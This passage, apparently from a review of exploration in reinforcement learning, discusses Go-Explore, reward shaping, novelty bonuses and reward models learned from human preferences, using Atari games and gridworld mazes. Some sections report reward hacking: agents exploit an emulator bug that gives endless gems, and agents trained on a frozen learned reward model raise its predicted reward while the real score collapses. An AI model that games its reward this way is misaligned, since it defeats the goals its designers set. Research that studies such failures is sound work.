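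The true score can therefore train a good Pitfall player, although the clipped score could not. The backward method also removes much of the deception. An agent that starts at the beginning of the game meets the logs before any treasure. Ecoffet and colleagues ended each demonstration at a treasure, so their agent learned about the treasure first. By the time its starting point had moved back to a log on the way there, it already expected a large reward beyond the log.

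### Whether Go-Explore was the first to score in Pitfall

In the abstract of their 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues call Go-Explore with domain knowledge the first algorithm to score above zero on Pitfall. Later in the paper, they exclude agents that relied on human demonstrations and agents tested only in the deterministic game. Agents of both kinds had already scored above zero. In 2018, Pohlen and colleagues' agent reached 3,997 points using recorded games. That same month, Aytar and colleagues' agent scored 76,813 by following videos, well above Go-Explore's average of 59,494. In the deterministic game, a method by Liu and colleagues had scored 15,000 with domain knowledge.

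Go-Explore was the first algorithm to score in Pitfall without human demonstrations in a test with some randomness, though in 2019 it still needed the room numbers.

### The objection about saved states

Uber announced Go-Explore in November 2018, before publishing a paper, and claimed a score of more than two million in Montezuma's Revenge. In a blog post the same day, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2018) pointed out that Uber had tested its agents only with no-op starts, while the agents it compared them with had faced sticky actions. The 2019 paper reports scores that address this criticism.

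Irpan's main objection was to the training. An agent that can load any saved state never has to find its way back to a distant room, and finding the way back is a large part of what makes the game hard for other agents. He cites experiments with simulated robots in which a wider choice of starting states improved results more than almost any change of learning algorithm. Around the same time, OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* noted that large gains in Montezuma's Revenge since 2016 had come only from human demonstrations or from access to the emulator's state.

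Irpan also doubted that a route found in a deterministic game is always a good basis for a robust player. He imagined an archery range with two targets, a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the best plan is to hit the tiny one every time. If wind reduces the chance of hitting the tiny one to 10 per cent and the wide one to 80 per cent, the tiny one averages 10 points per arrow and the wide one 40. But a search run without wind would still produce only demonstrations of the shot at the tiny bullseye. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness, giving the example of a search program that learns to run across a busy highway when there is a bridge nearby.

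"Go-Explore: a New Approach for Hard-Exploration Problems" (2019) argued that many uses of reinforcement learning need a player that can cope with randomness by the end of training, but not throughout it. Robots, for instance, often train in simulators, which researchers can make deterministic and reset at will. This is a good argument for using Go-Explore on such problems, but it doesn't make it fairer to compare Go-Explore with agents that had to play every game from the beginning.

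Loading saved states is also not enough by itself. Planning programs had loaded saved emulator states for years to try out moves before choosing one. UCT, a standard planning program, scored 0 in both games. It keeps no record of where it has been from one move to the next, and the first reward is too far away for it to find by looking ahead. Fractal Monte Carlo, a planning program that favours unfamiliar states, reached 5,600 in Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore's archive therefore seems to account for a good part of its success, along with the saved states.

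### Returning without saved states

*First return, then explore* answers the question more directly with a version that never loads a saved state. A neural network learns to travel to any cell in the archive, and the agent explores from there. Because distant cells are hard to reach directly, the network learns to follow the chain of cells along the best known route. It also trains repeatedly on its own rare successes so that it doesn't forget them. Ecoffet and colleagues report average scores of 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, both with domain knowledge. The scores were still rising when training stopped.

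These results show that the archive works without saved states, but they are only about an eighteenth and a fifth of what the 2020 version achieved with them. The network also doesn't learn from the score alone. It is trained to reach cells as well, which serve much the same purpose as the hand-picked objects of Kulkarni and colleagues or the video checkpoints of Aytar and colleagues. The version that answers Irpan's objection is therefore weaker evidence on whether the score is enough.

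This version has an advantage over random search because once the network can jump over a skull, it can do so in a new room too, instead of rediscovering the jump by chance. The researchers had it explore by heading for further cells half of the time and by taking random actions the other half. Exploring with the network found more than four times as many new cells as taking random actions.

Guo and colleagues independently had the same idea. In 2019 they proposed a trajectory-conditioned policy, a network that receives a past route as input and learns to follow it. Ecoffet and colleagues report that their own version scores considerably higher and needs less play.

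It is harder to say whether detachment and derailment were what held earlier agents back. Ecoffet and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that earns a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus, computed from the same cells that Go-Explore used, never earned a reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves with a fiftieth of the experience. But Go-Explore could load saved states and the other agent couldn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the archive's effect.

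Never Give Up is also evidence against a strong form of the diagnosis. It succeeded in Pitfall in the same year, though it started every game from the beginning and kept no archive of places to return to. Instead, its permanent within-game bonus addresses one cause of detachment.

### More play without a way to the points

If distance from the reward is the main problem, more training should help very little unless the agent also has a better way of reaching it. The results collected by Ecoffet and colleagues mostly fit this. No agent trained without an exploration bonus or demonstrations scored more than 2,500 in Montezuma's Revenge or above zero in Pitfall, even after as many as 22 billion frames, or nearly twelve years of play. These agents included Ape-X and IMPALA, which spread play over many machines and learn from far more of it than DQN did. R2D2 got no further with 35 billion frames.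 In Pitfall, such agents ended up standing still or moving back and forth near the start.

Go-Explore without domain knowledge used a similar number of frames to the other agents but differed in where it used them. Only 57 per cent of its searches finished the first level, so collecting ten successful routes takes about 17 or 18 searches of 1.2 billion frames each, or 21 billion frames. Training the player took another 4.35 billion, bringing the total to roughly 25 billion. The resulting player scored 43,763 in Montezuma's Revenge.

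### What a high score hides

In its best game of Montezuma's Revenge in 2019, Go-Explore scored 18,003,200 points, about fifteen times the human world record of 1,219,200. It completed 1,441 levels in 28.7 hours of game time. But every level after the third is almost the same as the third, so the score comes mostly from repeating one level for about 12,500 points each time. The score is evidence of remarkable reliability, but it is little better as evidence of exploration than a score of 100,000 would be. For the same reason, Go-Explore's average scores with domain knowledge depend heavily on how long the researchers let a game run. The usual limit is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours, and many games reached it with Joe still alive.

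The search also found a bug. After a certain series of moves, Joe stays in the treasure chamber indefinitely instead of dropping into the next level, and gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 searches that finished the first level without domain knowledge, the highest-scoring route used this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training the players because they would have inflated the scores.

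The removed routes earned the highest scores, but the researchers wanted a player that moves on through the pyramid, so the score was misspecified for their purpose. This didn't matter while agents were stuck in the first room, and the problem appeared only once a search was good enough to reach the treasure chamber.

Pitfall has a milder case. When Harry loses a life, he reappears at the left of the screen, so an agent that enters from the right can skip the rest of the screen by dying immediately. Losing a life doesn't lower the score, and Ecoffet and colleagues chose not to block this shortcut.

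Something similar happened in the 74,500-point game that Salimans and Chen's agent learned from a recorded demonstration. About four and a half minutes in, a key reappears, and the agent uses it to take a different route from the one in the demonstration. The notes to OpenAI's code say that the agent had learned to exploit a flaw in the emulator, but Salimans and Chen's paper says that the key reappears after enough time has passed, a feature of the game they hadn't known about. If the notes are right, the agent's route might not work on a real Atari console, whereas any patient player could use it if the paper is right. The score is 74,500 either way, and the researchers could discover the key only by watching the game.

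## Do added or learned rewards change what the agent pursues?

Most of the agents that did well in both games trained on something besides the score, such as a novelty bonus or checkpoints from a video. Extra reward can help an agent score points, but it can also make some other behaviour worth more than scoring. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified which extra rewards can never change the best behaviour in this way.

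### Extra rewards that cancel out

The designer first gives every state a number, called its potential and written $\Phi(s)$, which should be higher for states that seem closer to success. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns, on top of the normal reward,

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a game of $T$ moves, the discounted extra rewards add up to

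$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. If the potential is zero when the game ends, the extra reward totals $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. This changes the value of every plan from that start by the same amount, so the best plan remains the same.

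For example, suppose an agent stands beside a key. It can pick the key up, put it down again, or carry it to a door, which it opens ten steps after picking up the key. Opening the door earns 1 and ends the game. (Joe can't put a key down, but he can go up and down a ladder as often as he likes.) To encourage the agent to take the key, a designer might add 0.5 for every pickup. Alternatively, the designer could set the potential at 0.5 while the agent holds the key and at 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two plans are worth:

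| Plan | Door reward only | With 0.5 per pickup | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key to the door | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Pick the key up and put it down forever | 0 | 25.1 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the agent does best by picking up and putting down the key forever and never going near the door. A smaller bonus hardly helps, because this loop is still the better plan at anything above about 0.02 per pickup. With the potential, picking up the key earns $0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.495$. Putting it down one step later gives a reward of $-0.5$, which is $-0.495$ after discounting, so the loop earns nothing in total. The agent still gets a reward as soon as it takes the key, long before it has opened the door.

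Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may lead the agent to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged too, as when Ecoffet and colleagues multiplied Pitfall's rewards by 0.001, whereas clipping rewards can change which policy is best.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. The potential does no harm because it acts as an initial guess that experience corrects.

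A useful potential is hard to choose. The ideal one would be the true value of each state. By the Bellman equation, the best action would then earn zero on average and every other action less, so the agent could choose well without looking ahead. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the game. Ng and colleagues describe rougher potentials based on the distance to the goal or on subgoals. In Montezuma's Revenge, such a potential might rise as the agent reaches the first ladder, the rope and the ledge. Designing it would take the same knowledge of the room as writing Kaplan and colleagues' instructions.

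Those instructions, and the video checkpoints of Aytar and colleagues, avoided the endless loop more simply, because the agent had to complete them more or less in order and could be rewarded for each only once. This limits the harm but doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the agent keeps the added reward. An agent that follows twenty instructions and then dies without a point has still done well by its own reward. Under a potential, it would lose all of that added reward when the game ended.

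The theorem is about the best possible policy, which an agent with limited training or foresight may never find. Singh and colleagues argue for giving such limited agents rewards that differ from the designer's goal.

### Why novelty bonuses fall outside the theorem

A novelty bonus doesn't have this form because it depends on how often the agent has been somewhere before. The same step brings a large bonus the first time and a small one the hundredth. The bonus is also never negative. If an agent leaves a room and comes back, the rewards from a potential cancel out, while a count-based bonus adds reward in both directions.

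Researchers usually rely on the bonus fading. A rough calculation shows how far it has to fade. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of $b$ on every step forever is worth $b/(1-0.99) = 100\,b$, and a key 50 steps away is worth $0.99^{50} \approx 0.6$. An agent interested in nothing beyond that key would rather linger on a screen than fetch it as long as the bonus stays above 0.006. The pseudo-count bonus of Bellemare and colleagues falls below that once the pseudo-count reaches about 70. (This exaggerates the attraction, since the bonus keeps falling while the agent lingers.)

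Fading also makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn from a reward that is disappearing. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues describe these short-lived rewards as stepping stones to new states nearby. When they trained on more copies of the game at once, they kept the predictor's training batches the same size so that the bonus wouldn't vanish sooner.

If the bonus fades too slowly or not at all, the agent may never start pursuing the score. Randomness in the environment can slow or prevent this fading.

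### The noisy television

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with a bonus for failing to predict what happens next. If $p$ is the probability that the agent's prediction model gives to the next observation, the bonus is

$$r^i = -\log p.$$

Once the model has learned what a corridor looks like, a step along it has a probability close to 1 and earns nothing. Now suppose the agent has a remote control that switches a television to one of 30 channels at random. Even a perfect model can give each channel only a probability of 1/30, so every press earns $\log 30 \approx 3.4$, however often the agent has pressed before. (In practice the researchers used the squared error of the prediction, which has the same weakness.)

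Researchers had mostly discussed this as a thought experiment before Burda and colleagues tested it in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned 1 point for reaching it. It could move forwards, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal did not find it in any trial, while agents that also had the prediction bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel, which drastically slowed learning. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

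Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed this effect in the games they tested, so they built the maze. Two months later, three of them and another colleague identified it as the reason an agent with a prediction bonus kept going back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The agent behaved similarly in Pitfall and Private Eye, another game with sparse rewards. There, it averaged 33 points in Private Eye, while an otherwise similar agent with random network distillation averaged 8,666.

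Random network distillation avoids this trap because its target never changes. But noise can produce an endless supply of pictures that the predictor has never trained on, which may keep its errors high. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested the method in a small maze where the agent saw only the squares around it. Without noise, the agent explored the whole maze and then lost interest, as it should, but it did far worse in one of the noisy versions.

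### When seeking novelty also earns points

A bonus can also change an agent's aim without hurting its score. In the curiosity study by Burda and colleagues, agents trained on 48 Atari games with the prediction bonus as their only reward and no signal that a game had ended. They still scored higher than random play in 70 to 75 per cent of the games, depending on how the program represented the screen. In Breakout, breaking bricks earns points and also produces patterns the agent hasn't seen before. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which is already familiar, so the agent learned to stay alive.

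The researchers suggest that this happens because game designers keep players interested by showing them new things as they progress. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents scored lower than random play, either because novelty and points were barely related or because the agents explored badly.

Two-player Pong shows the difference in aim most clearly. An agent trained on the score would have tried to end the rally. When curious agents controlled both paddles, neither had any reason to win, and the rallies grew so long that the emulator began to cycle through random background colours.

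Hiding the end of the game from the agent also matters because, as Burda and colleagues point out, this signal can reveal much of the information in the score. In Breakout, an agent can get a high score when its only reward is 1 for every step it stays alive. An agent whose rewards are negative will try to end the game as soon as possible.

### Dancing with skulls

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained with random network distillation often kept interacting with dangerous objects after it had collected all the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved in and out between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall.

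They suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach. An agent spends far more time standing on a platform than in mid-air above a skull, so the predictor gets fewer examples of the jump and its errors there shrink more slowly. The timing may also help explain the behavior, because when the agent expects no more points, even a tiny bonus is enough to determine what it does next.

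This behavior is a milder form of the endless loop in the key example. The agent may lose little by it when it has run out of points it can reach. But each life it loses to a skull is one it can't use to look for new rooms, which the bonus was meant to help it find.

### Rewarding what the agent can learn

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* bases its bonus on how much the predictions improve. The authors train one network to predict the next observation and a second to estimate how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

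$$r^i = g(o,a) - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the current squared error and $g(o,a)$ is the second network's estimate of the earlier one, given the observation $o$ and the action $a$. If static on a television produces a log error of 5 before the update and 5 after it, the bonus is 0. If the error in a new room falls from 5 to 3, the bonus is 2.

The program uses a second network because a single direct comparison of the old and new networks' errors can come out negative by chance, even when the network has learned something. The second network averages over such chance results. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, this bonus is provably zero exactly when the observations have taught the prediction network nothing.

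Ordinary learning progress also has a limit that counts don't have. If an agent earns $e_n - e_{n+1}$ each time its error on some screen falls, the total is

$$(e_0 - e_1) + (e_1 - e_2) + \dots + (e_{n-1} - e_n) = e_0 - e_n,$$

which can never exceed the first error. The terms cancel much as potentials do, though over the course of training rather than along a path through the game. By contrast, the pseudo-count bonus for 10,000 visits to a single screen adds up to about 10, or ten keys' worth of clipped reward, and keeps growing. The limit is only approximate for the actual method, which uses logarithms and can pay for several visits between two updates.

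The authors tested resistance to noise on a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that the agents visited:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
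| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error, ignoring what the agent can't influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress had the smallest drop in exploration when noise was added, but without noise it explored less than two of the other three methods. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results varied by about 15 percentage points between the five runs.

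The comparison on Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent needed only 20 million steps, is less precise. The paper gives 50 million steps for random network distillation in one place and more than 40 million for the compared methods in another, and its text doesn't state the scores. The paper's own version of Never Give Up earned nothing in 50 million steps, but the original trained for 35 billion frames, so this result is weak evidence about that method.

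A learning-progress bonus can still reward an agent for behavior that doesn't raise its score. For example, the agent could spend a long time learning to predict exactly how a skull rolls, which would improve its predictions but earn no points.

### What the best possible agent would do

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026) works out which behaviour earns the largest bonus, regardless of how an agent might learn it. This rules out bad training as the explanation for an agent getting stuck at a television.

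The paper describes a hypothetical machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. If the agent inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. If it plays, the display responds to button presses with digits and random colours, according to a rule the agent already knows. Either way, the agent will hear the alarm if it rings.

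To compare the two choices, the authors ask whether the records from one would let somebody produce a convincing imitation of the records from the other. An agent that inspected can imitate the display, because the rule for the colours is known. An agent that played can't imitate the inspection. However long it has waited in silence, the alarm might still ring later or might never ring, so it can only guess. If an agent inspects with probability $s$, the error of the best imitation is

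$$\frac{1-s}{2},$$

which is zero for an agent that always inspects and one half for an agent that never does. By this standard, inspecting is strictly better exploration.

Yet a count-based bonus favours the display. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 observations, each earning $1/\sqrt{n}$ the $n$th time the agent sees it. After inspection, almost every observation is the same blank, so the total is about 200. If the agent plays, half of the observations are blanks from the silent alarm, and it can split the other half between two colours, for a total of about 340. For any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that earns the most from this bonus provably skips the inspection.

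The bonus for each observation fades here, but that doesn't protect the agent. The bonus for four kinds of observation fades more slowly than the bonus for one, even if none of the four teaches the agent anything.

Rewarding surprise has the same result, whatever the discount factor. So does rewarding empowerment, which is how much the agent's actions can influence what it sees next, when the agent maximises the long-run average of that reward. The results are better for information gain, a reward for reducing the agent's uncertainty. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent doesn't discount the future, the total reward is higher whenever exploration is strictly better.

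These proofs don't show how often real agents fall into the trap. Montezuma's Revenge has no permanent choice at the start, and agents with count-based bonuses did find new rooms there. An agent in training may also come across the useful information before it settles on the behaviour with the largest bonus. But the proofs do show that a better learner would not necessarily fix the problem, since it would find the display sooner.

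### Training on a learned reward

A designer could train the reward on human judgement instead of rewarding novelty. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tried this on nine games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, chosen because they are hard to explore. The agent never received the score. The researchers also blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model couldn't read it, and didn't tell the agent when it lost a life or a game ended.

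Training went as follows:

1. The agent learned to imitate an expert's recorded games. For Montezuma's Revenge there were five, about 20 minutes of play in all, with an average score of 33,220.
2. It played on its own, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of short clips from these games. Each clip lasted 1.7 seconds.
3. The reward model trained on the comparisons, and the agent trained on the recordings again, this time with rewards from the model.
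4. The agent then played 50 million decisions with the model's output as its reward. Every 100,000 decisions, the program chose new clips, and the model trained on the annotator's new comparisons.

The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours and covered less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. In most experiments, the annotator was a program that always preferred the clip with more game points. This let the researchers run many tests and separate errors in the reward model from disagreements about what good play is. In some runs, the program also generated comparisons by ranking a clip of the expert above a clip of the early agent.

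Without recordings, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons it received. An annotator can't prefer a clip of Joe taking the key if Joe never gets there. With recordings and the automatic comparisons, the average scores in the three hard games were:

| Game | Expert's recordings | Trained on the reward model | Trained on the real score |
|---|---|---|---|
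| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |

The last column shows Hester and colleagues' agent, which learned from the same recordings but received the score at every step. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on the learned reward got about two thirds as far as theirs. In Private Eye it did better than theirs, but only because of the automatic comparisons. Without them, training on the annotator's judgements made the agent considerably worse than plain imitation did.

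Sparse points also make it harder to train from comparisons between clips. When neither clip contains a reward, the annotator program can only label them equal, and in Montezuma's Revenge this happens most of the time. Comparisons also don't record the size of the difference, so the result is the same whether a 10-point clip is compared with one worth 11 points or one worth 100.

### What human annotators taught the agent

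The researchers also hired people with no reinforcement learning experience to compare the clips. In most games, the agents did about as well with these people's comparisons as with the simulated annotator's. In Montezuma's Revenge they did clearly worse with the human comparisons, and Ibarz and colleagues give two reasons.

People made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. That error rate was tolerable in most games but not in Montezuma's Revenge. If only one pair in twenty showed a reward, 340 of 6,800 comparisons would give the model any information about points, while a 7 per cent error rate would produce 476 wrong answers.

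The other reason is that people marked down clips in which Joe died. The game score doesn't do this, and Hosu and Rebedea had blamed the score for exactly that when their agent failed to avoid monsters. But the penalty made the agent passive. If reaching the key is worth 1, a death costs $c$, and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in death, then trying is better than standing still only if

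$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Without a penalty for dying, trying for the key is worthwhile if there is any chance of success. If the penalty equals the reward for the key, the agent has to succeed more than half the time, which a beginner doesn't do. By penalizing deaths, the annotators gave Montezuma's Revenge the feature that makes Pitfall so hard, which is that the agent learns from early losses to stay where it is.

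People also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference created "reward pits", the researchers' term for places where the agent kept repeating the same fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball go because the restart gave it an easy hit.

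### A frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from their most successful run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This should have been easier than the original task, because the new agent had a finished reward model from the first step.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward predicted by the model kept rising during training while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that got high reward from the model but earned few points in the game. The paper links to videos of these exploits instead of describing them.

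The researchers do explain one weakness that makes them possible. The model learns from whole clips of 25 decisions, so it can match the score well over a long stretch of play and still give rewards at the wrong moments. Suppose it gives part of the reward for the key to the steps just before Joe touches it. An agent that takes the key collects this part once, but one that hovers beside the key could keep collecting it, just as the agent in the earlier example could earn 0.5 for every pickup.

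When the annotator kept comparing new clips throughout training, the exploits didn't last. Once the agent used one often enough for it to appear in the clips, the annotator marked it down and the reward model changed. Performance still dropped for a while in some runs, particularly when the comparisons contained errors. So the same reward model could be good enough for the agent it was trained with but badly wrong for another agent that went to different places.

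### Hard to reach and hard to fool

A reward model or a novelty bonus gives a value to every screen, so the agent has something to learn from almost at once. But any of those values can be wrong, and training steers the agent towards screens whose values are too high. The game score doesn't have this weakness, because the console adds 100 points when Joe touches the key and nothing when he only gets close. This also makes rewards rare. Salimans and Chen estimate that random play earns one only about once in half a million steps.

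Agents can exploit the game score too, as the endless gems in the treasure chamber show. But Go-Explore had to get through a whole level before it could find that bug, whereas the frozen reward models failed with agents that played much worse.

Several of the successful methods based the final choice of policy on the game score. Never Give Up explored with a bonus but used its score-only policy for testing, and Agent57 chose between its policies by their game scores alone. A bad bonus can then waste training time, but it can't make a low-scoring policy look good. This approach requires a score that the designer trusts. Without one, somebody has to keep checking what the agent does, as the annotators did in the runs where the exploits didn't last.

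## Do the results carry over to other games?

Most of the evidence for exploration bonuses comes from Montezuma's Revenge, and researchers usually tuned their methods on the same game, for example by trying several weights for the bonus and keeping the one that scored highest. A sceptic can say that years of this produced methods that work well only on that game. Researchers also tended to introduce new bonuses together with a stronger learning program and more training. The pseudo-count agent trained for 100 million frames and the agent with random network distillation for nearly 2 billion, so the second agent's higher score doesn't show that its bonus was better.

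### One learner, sixty games

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tested several exploration methods on the same learner to isolate the effect of the bonus (*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2021). The learner was a version of Rainbow with its three most important components. They combined it with pseudo-counts from two density models, with random network distillation, and with a bonus for failing to predict what happens next. For comparison, they also ran it with epsilon-greedy alone and with network noise. They trained each agent for 200 million frames with sticky actions and tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual.

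These are the average scores in the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had listed as hard to explore with sparse rewards. The pseudo-counts in the table use the simple density model from 2016:

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | Pseudo-counts | Random network distillation | Prediction error | Network noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
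| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall | −5 | −7 | −2 | −36 | −16 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |

Two of the bonuses raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge more than sixfold. In the other six games, no bonus clearly beat epsilon-greedy, and in Gravitar all of them did worse.

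The results are similar in the rest of the Atari games. In the final scores that Ali Taïga and colleagues list for 60 games, random network distillation beat epsilon-greedy in 25, lost in 34 and tied in one. Most of the margins were small, but some of the losses were large. In Chopper Command, random network distillation scored 2,675 against 12,578 for epsilon-greedy, and in Elevator Action the 2016 pseudo-counts scored 0 against 75,946. Pseudo-counts did better in some games, such as Seaquest, where they scored 27,028 against 16,045. The most consistent improvement came from network noise, which adds no reward.

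Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge doesn't seem to explain why the bonuses didn't help in most other games. The researchers retuned two of the bonuses on five easier games, including Pong and Breakout. Both bonuses still did much better than epsilon-greedy in Montezuma's Revenge and no better in most other games. Retuning gave random network distillation the same weight as before, so its poor results elsewhere can't come from a weight that suited only Montezuma's Revenge.

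Extending training to a billion frames didn't help much either. Scores in the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, and only random network distillation improved its score in Montezuma's Revenge.

Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow already provides some of the bonus's benefit. Its prioritised replay trains the agent often on a rare success, so the agent can learn to repeat it with less help from a bonus. They also point out that these games became known as hard to explore because DQN failed at them. Rainbow with epsilon-greedy scores 1,592 in Venture, more than the human tester's 1,188, so that reputation was partly due to DQN's limitations.

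This is a strong case against the claim that bonuses help in general. But the paper's results don't fully support its other conclusions, that bonuses can't surpass epsilon-greedy and that changes in the learner may better explain the gains in Montezuma's Revenge. With the same learner, adding a bonus raised the score from 780 to about 5,000. A better learner does seem to explain the apparent progress from one bonus to the next, since the 2016 pseudo-counts did about as well as random network distillation when both ran on Rainbow.

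*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), a shorter version of the paper, acknowledges that the test used only the bonus from random network distillation, without the other techniques that had been critical to that method's original score. The test also included no bonus that reset at the start of each game. Never Give Up used one and scored thousands of points in Pitfall, so the negative result for that game holds for bonuses that fade over training but not for bonuses in general.

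### Levels that change every game

All Atari agents benefit from layouts that stay the same from game to game. The first room of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, always has the same ladders and the same key, so what an agent learns about it in one game still holds in the next. Many other test games generate a new level at random each time. A method can depend on the fixed layout without anybody noticing until the layout changes.

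Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, tried this in MiniGrid, a set of small puzzles on a grid. They trained agents for 50 million frames in mazes of ten rooms, with the bonus as the only reward, and mapped where the agents went. An agent that moved at random never left the first room. The others got this far:

| Bonus | Same maze every game | New maze every game |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | room 9 | room 4 |
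| Random network distillation | room 9 | room 3 |
| Prediction error | room 6 | room 2 |
| RIDE | room 10 | room 10 |

The older bonuses work poorly in a new maze because nearly everything there is unfamiliar. When the walls are rearranged, turning on the spot produces a picture the agent has never seen, and so does opening a door. The agent gets about the same bonus for both, so the bonus doesn't teach it which one helps it get further. In one maze, random network distillation gave an average bonus of 0.0032 for opening a door and 0.0031 for turning.

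RIDE, the bonus proposed by Raileanu and Rocktäschel, pays the agent for changing its surroundings. A trained network turns each observation $s$ into a list of numbers $\phi(s)$ that tends to leave out whatever the agent can't influence, and the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$r^i = \frac{\lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert}{\sqrt{N_{\text{game}}(s')}},$$

where $N_{\text{game}}(s')$ is the number of visits to $s'$ in the current game. The top of the fraction is large when an action changes a lot, and the bottom stops the agent from opening and closing the same door forever. Opening a door earned 0.049 on average, a step forward 0.018 and a turn 0.007. None of these amounts depends on whether the agent has met this particular maze before.

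A fixed layout can also make a bonus seem less necessary than it is. On a harder maze, an agent without a bonus learned to reach the goal when the layout stayed the same. It failed on new layouts, as did the agents whose bonuses came from counts or random network distillation.

### Novelty over a lifetime or within one game

One possible fix for lifetime counts is to ignore the picture and count only the agent's position on the map, so that the squares of a new maze are no longer all unfamiliar. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) tested this in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* and found the opposite problem, that squares in a new maze could count as familiar before the agent had explored them.

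Their agent had to cross six rooms with walls of lava, which ended the game at a touch, and earned a reward only at the exit. A lifetime bonus paid $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a square visited $N$ times in all of training. A within-game bonus paid 1 for the first visit to a square in the current game and 0 after that. The researchers varied how many different maps the agent could meet, and measured its average reward:

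| Number of maps | Lifetime bonus | Within-game bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new one every game | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Ten maps were enough to make the lifetime bonus nearly useless. Suppose the agent has stood on the top-left square 10,000 times on earlier maps. The lifetime bonus there has fallen to 0.01, so the agent has little reason to go back, even though the exit may be in that corner on the current map.

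The within-game bonus has its own weakness when the map is the same in every game. If the map has ten long corridors, with a reward at the end of only one, and each game is just long enough to walk down one corridor, every corridor earns the same within-game bonus. The agent has no reason to switch, and a one in ten chance of having settled on the right corridor. A lifetime bonus shrinks in a corridor the agent already knows, so the agent tries another. On such a map, Henaff and colleagues measured an average reward of 0.96 with the lifetime bonus and 0.10 with the within-game bonus.

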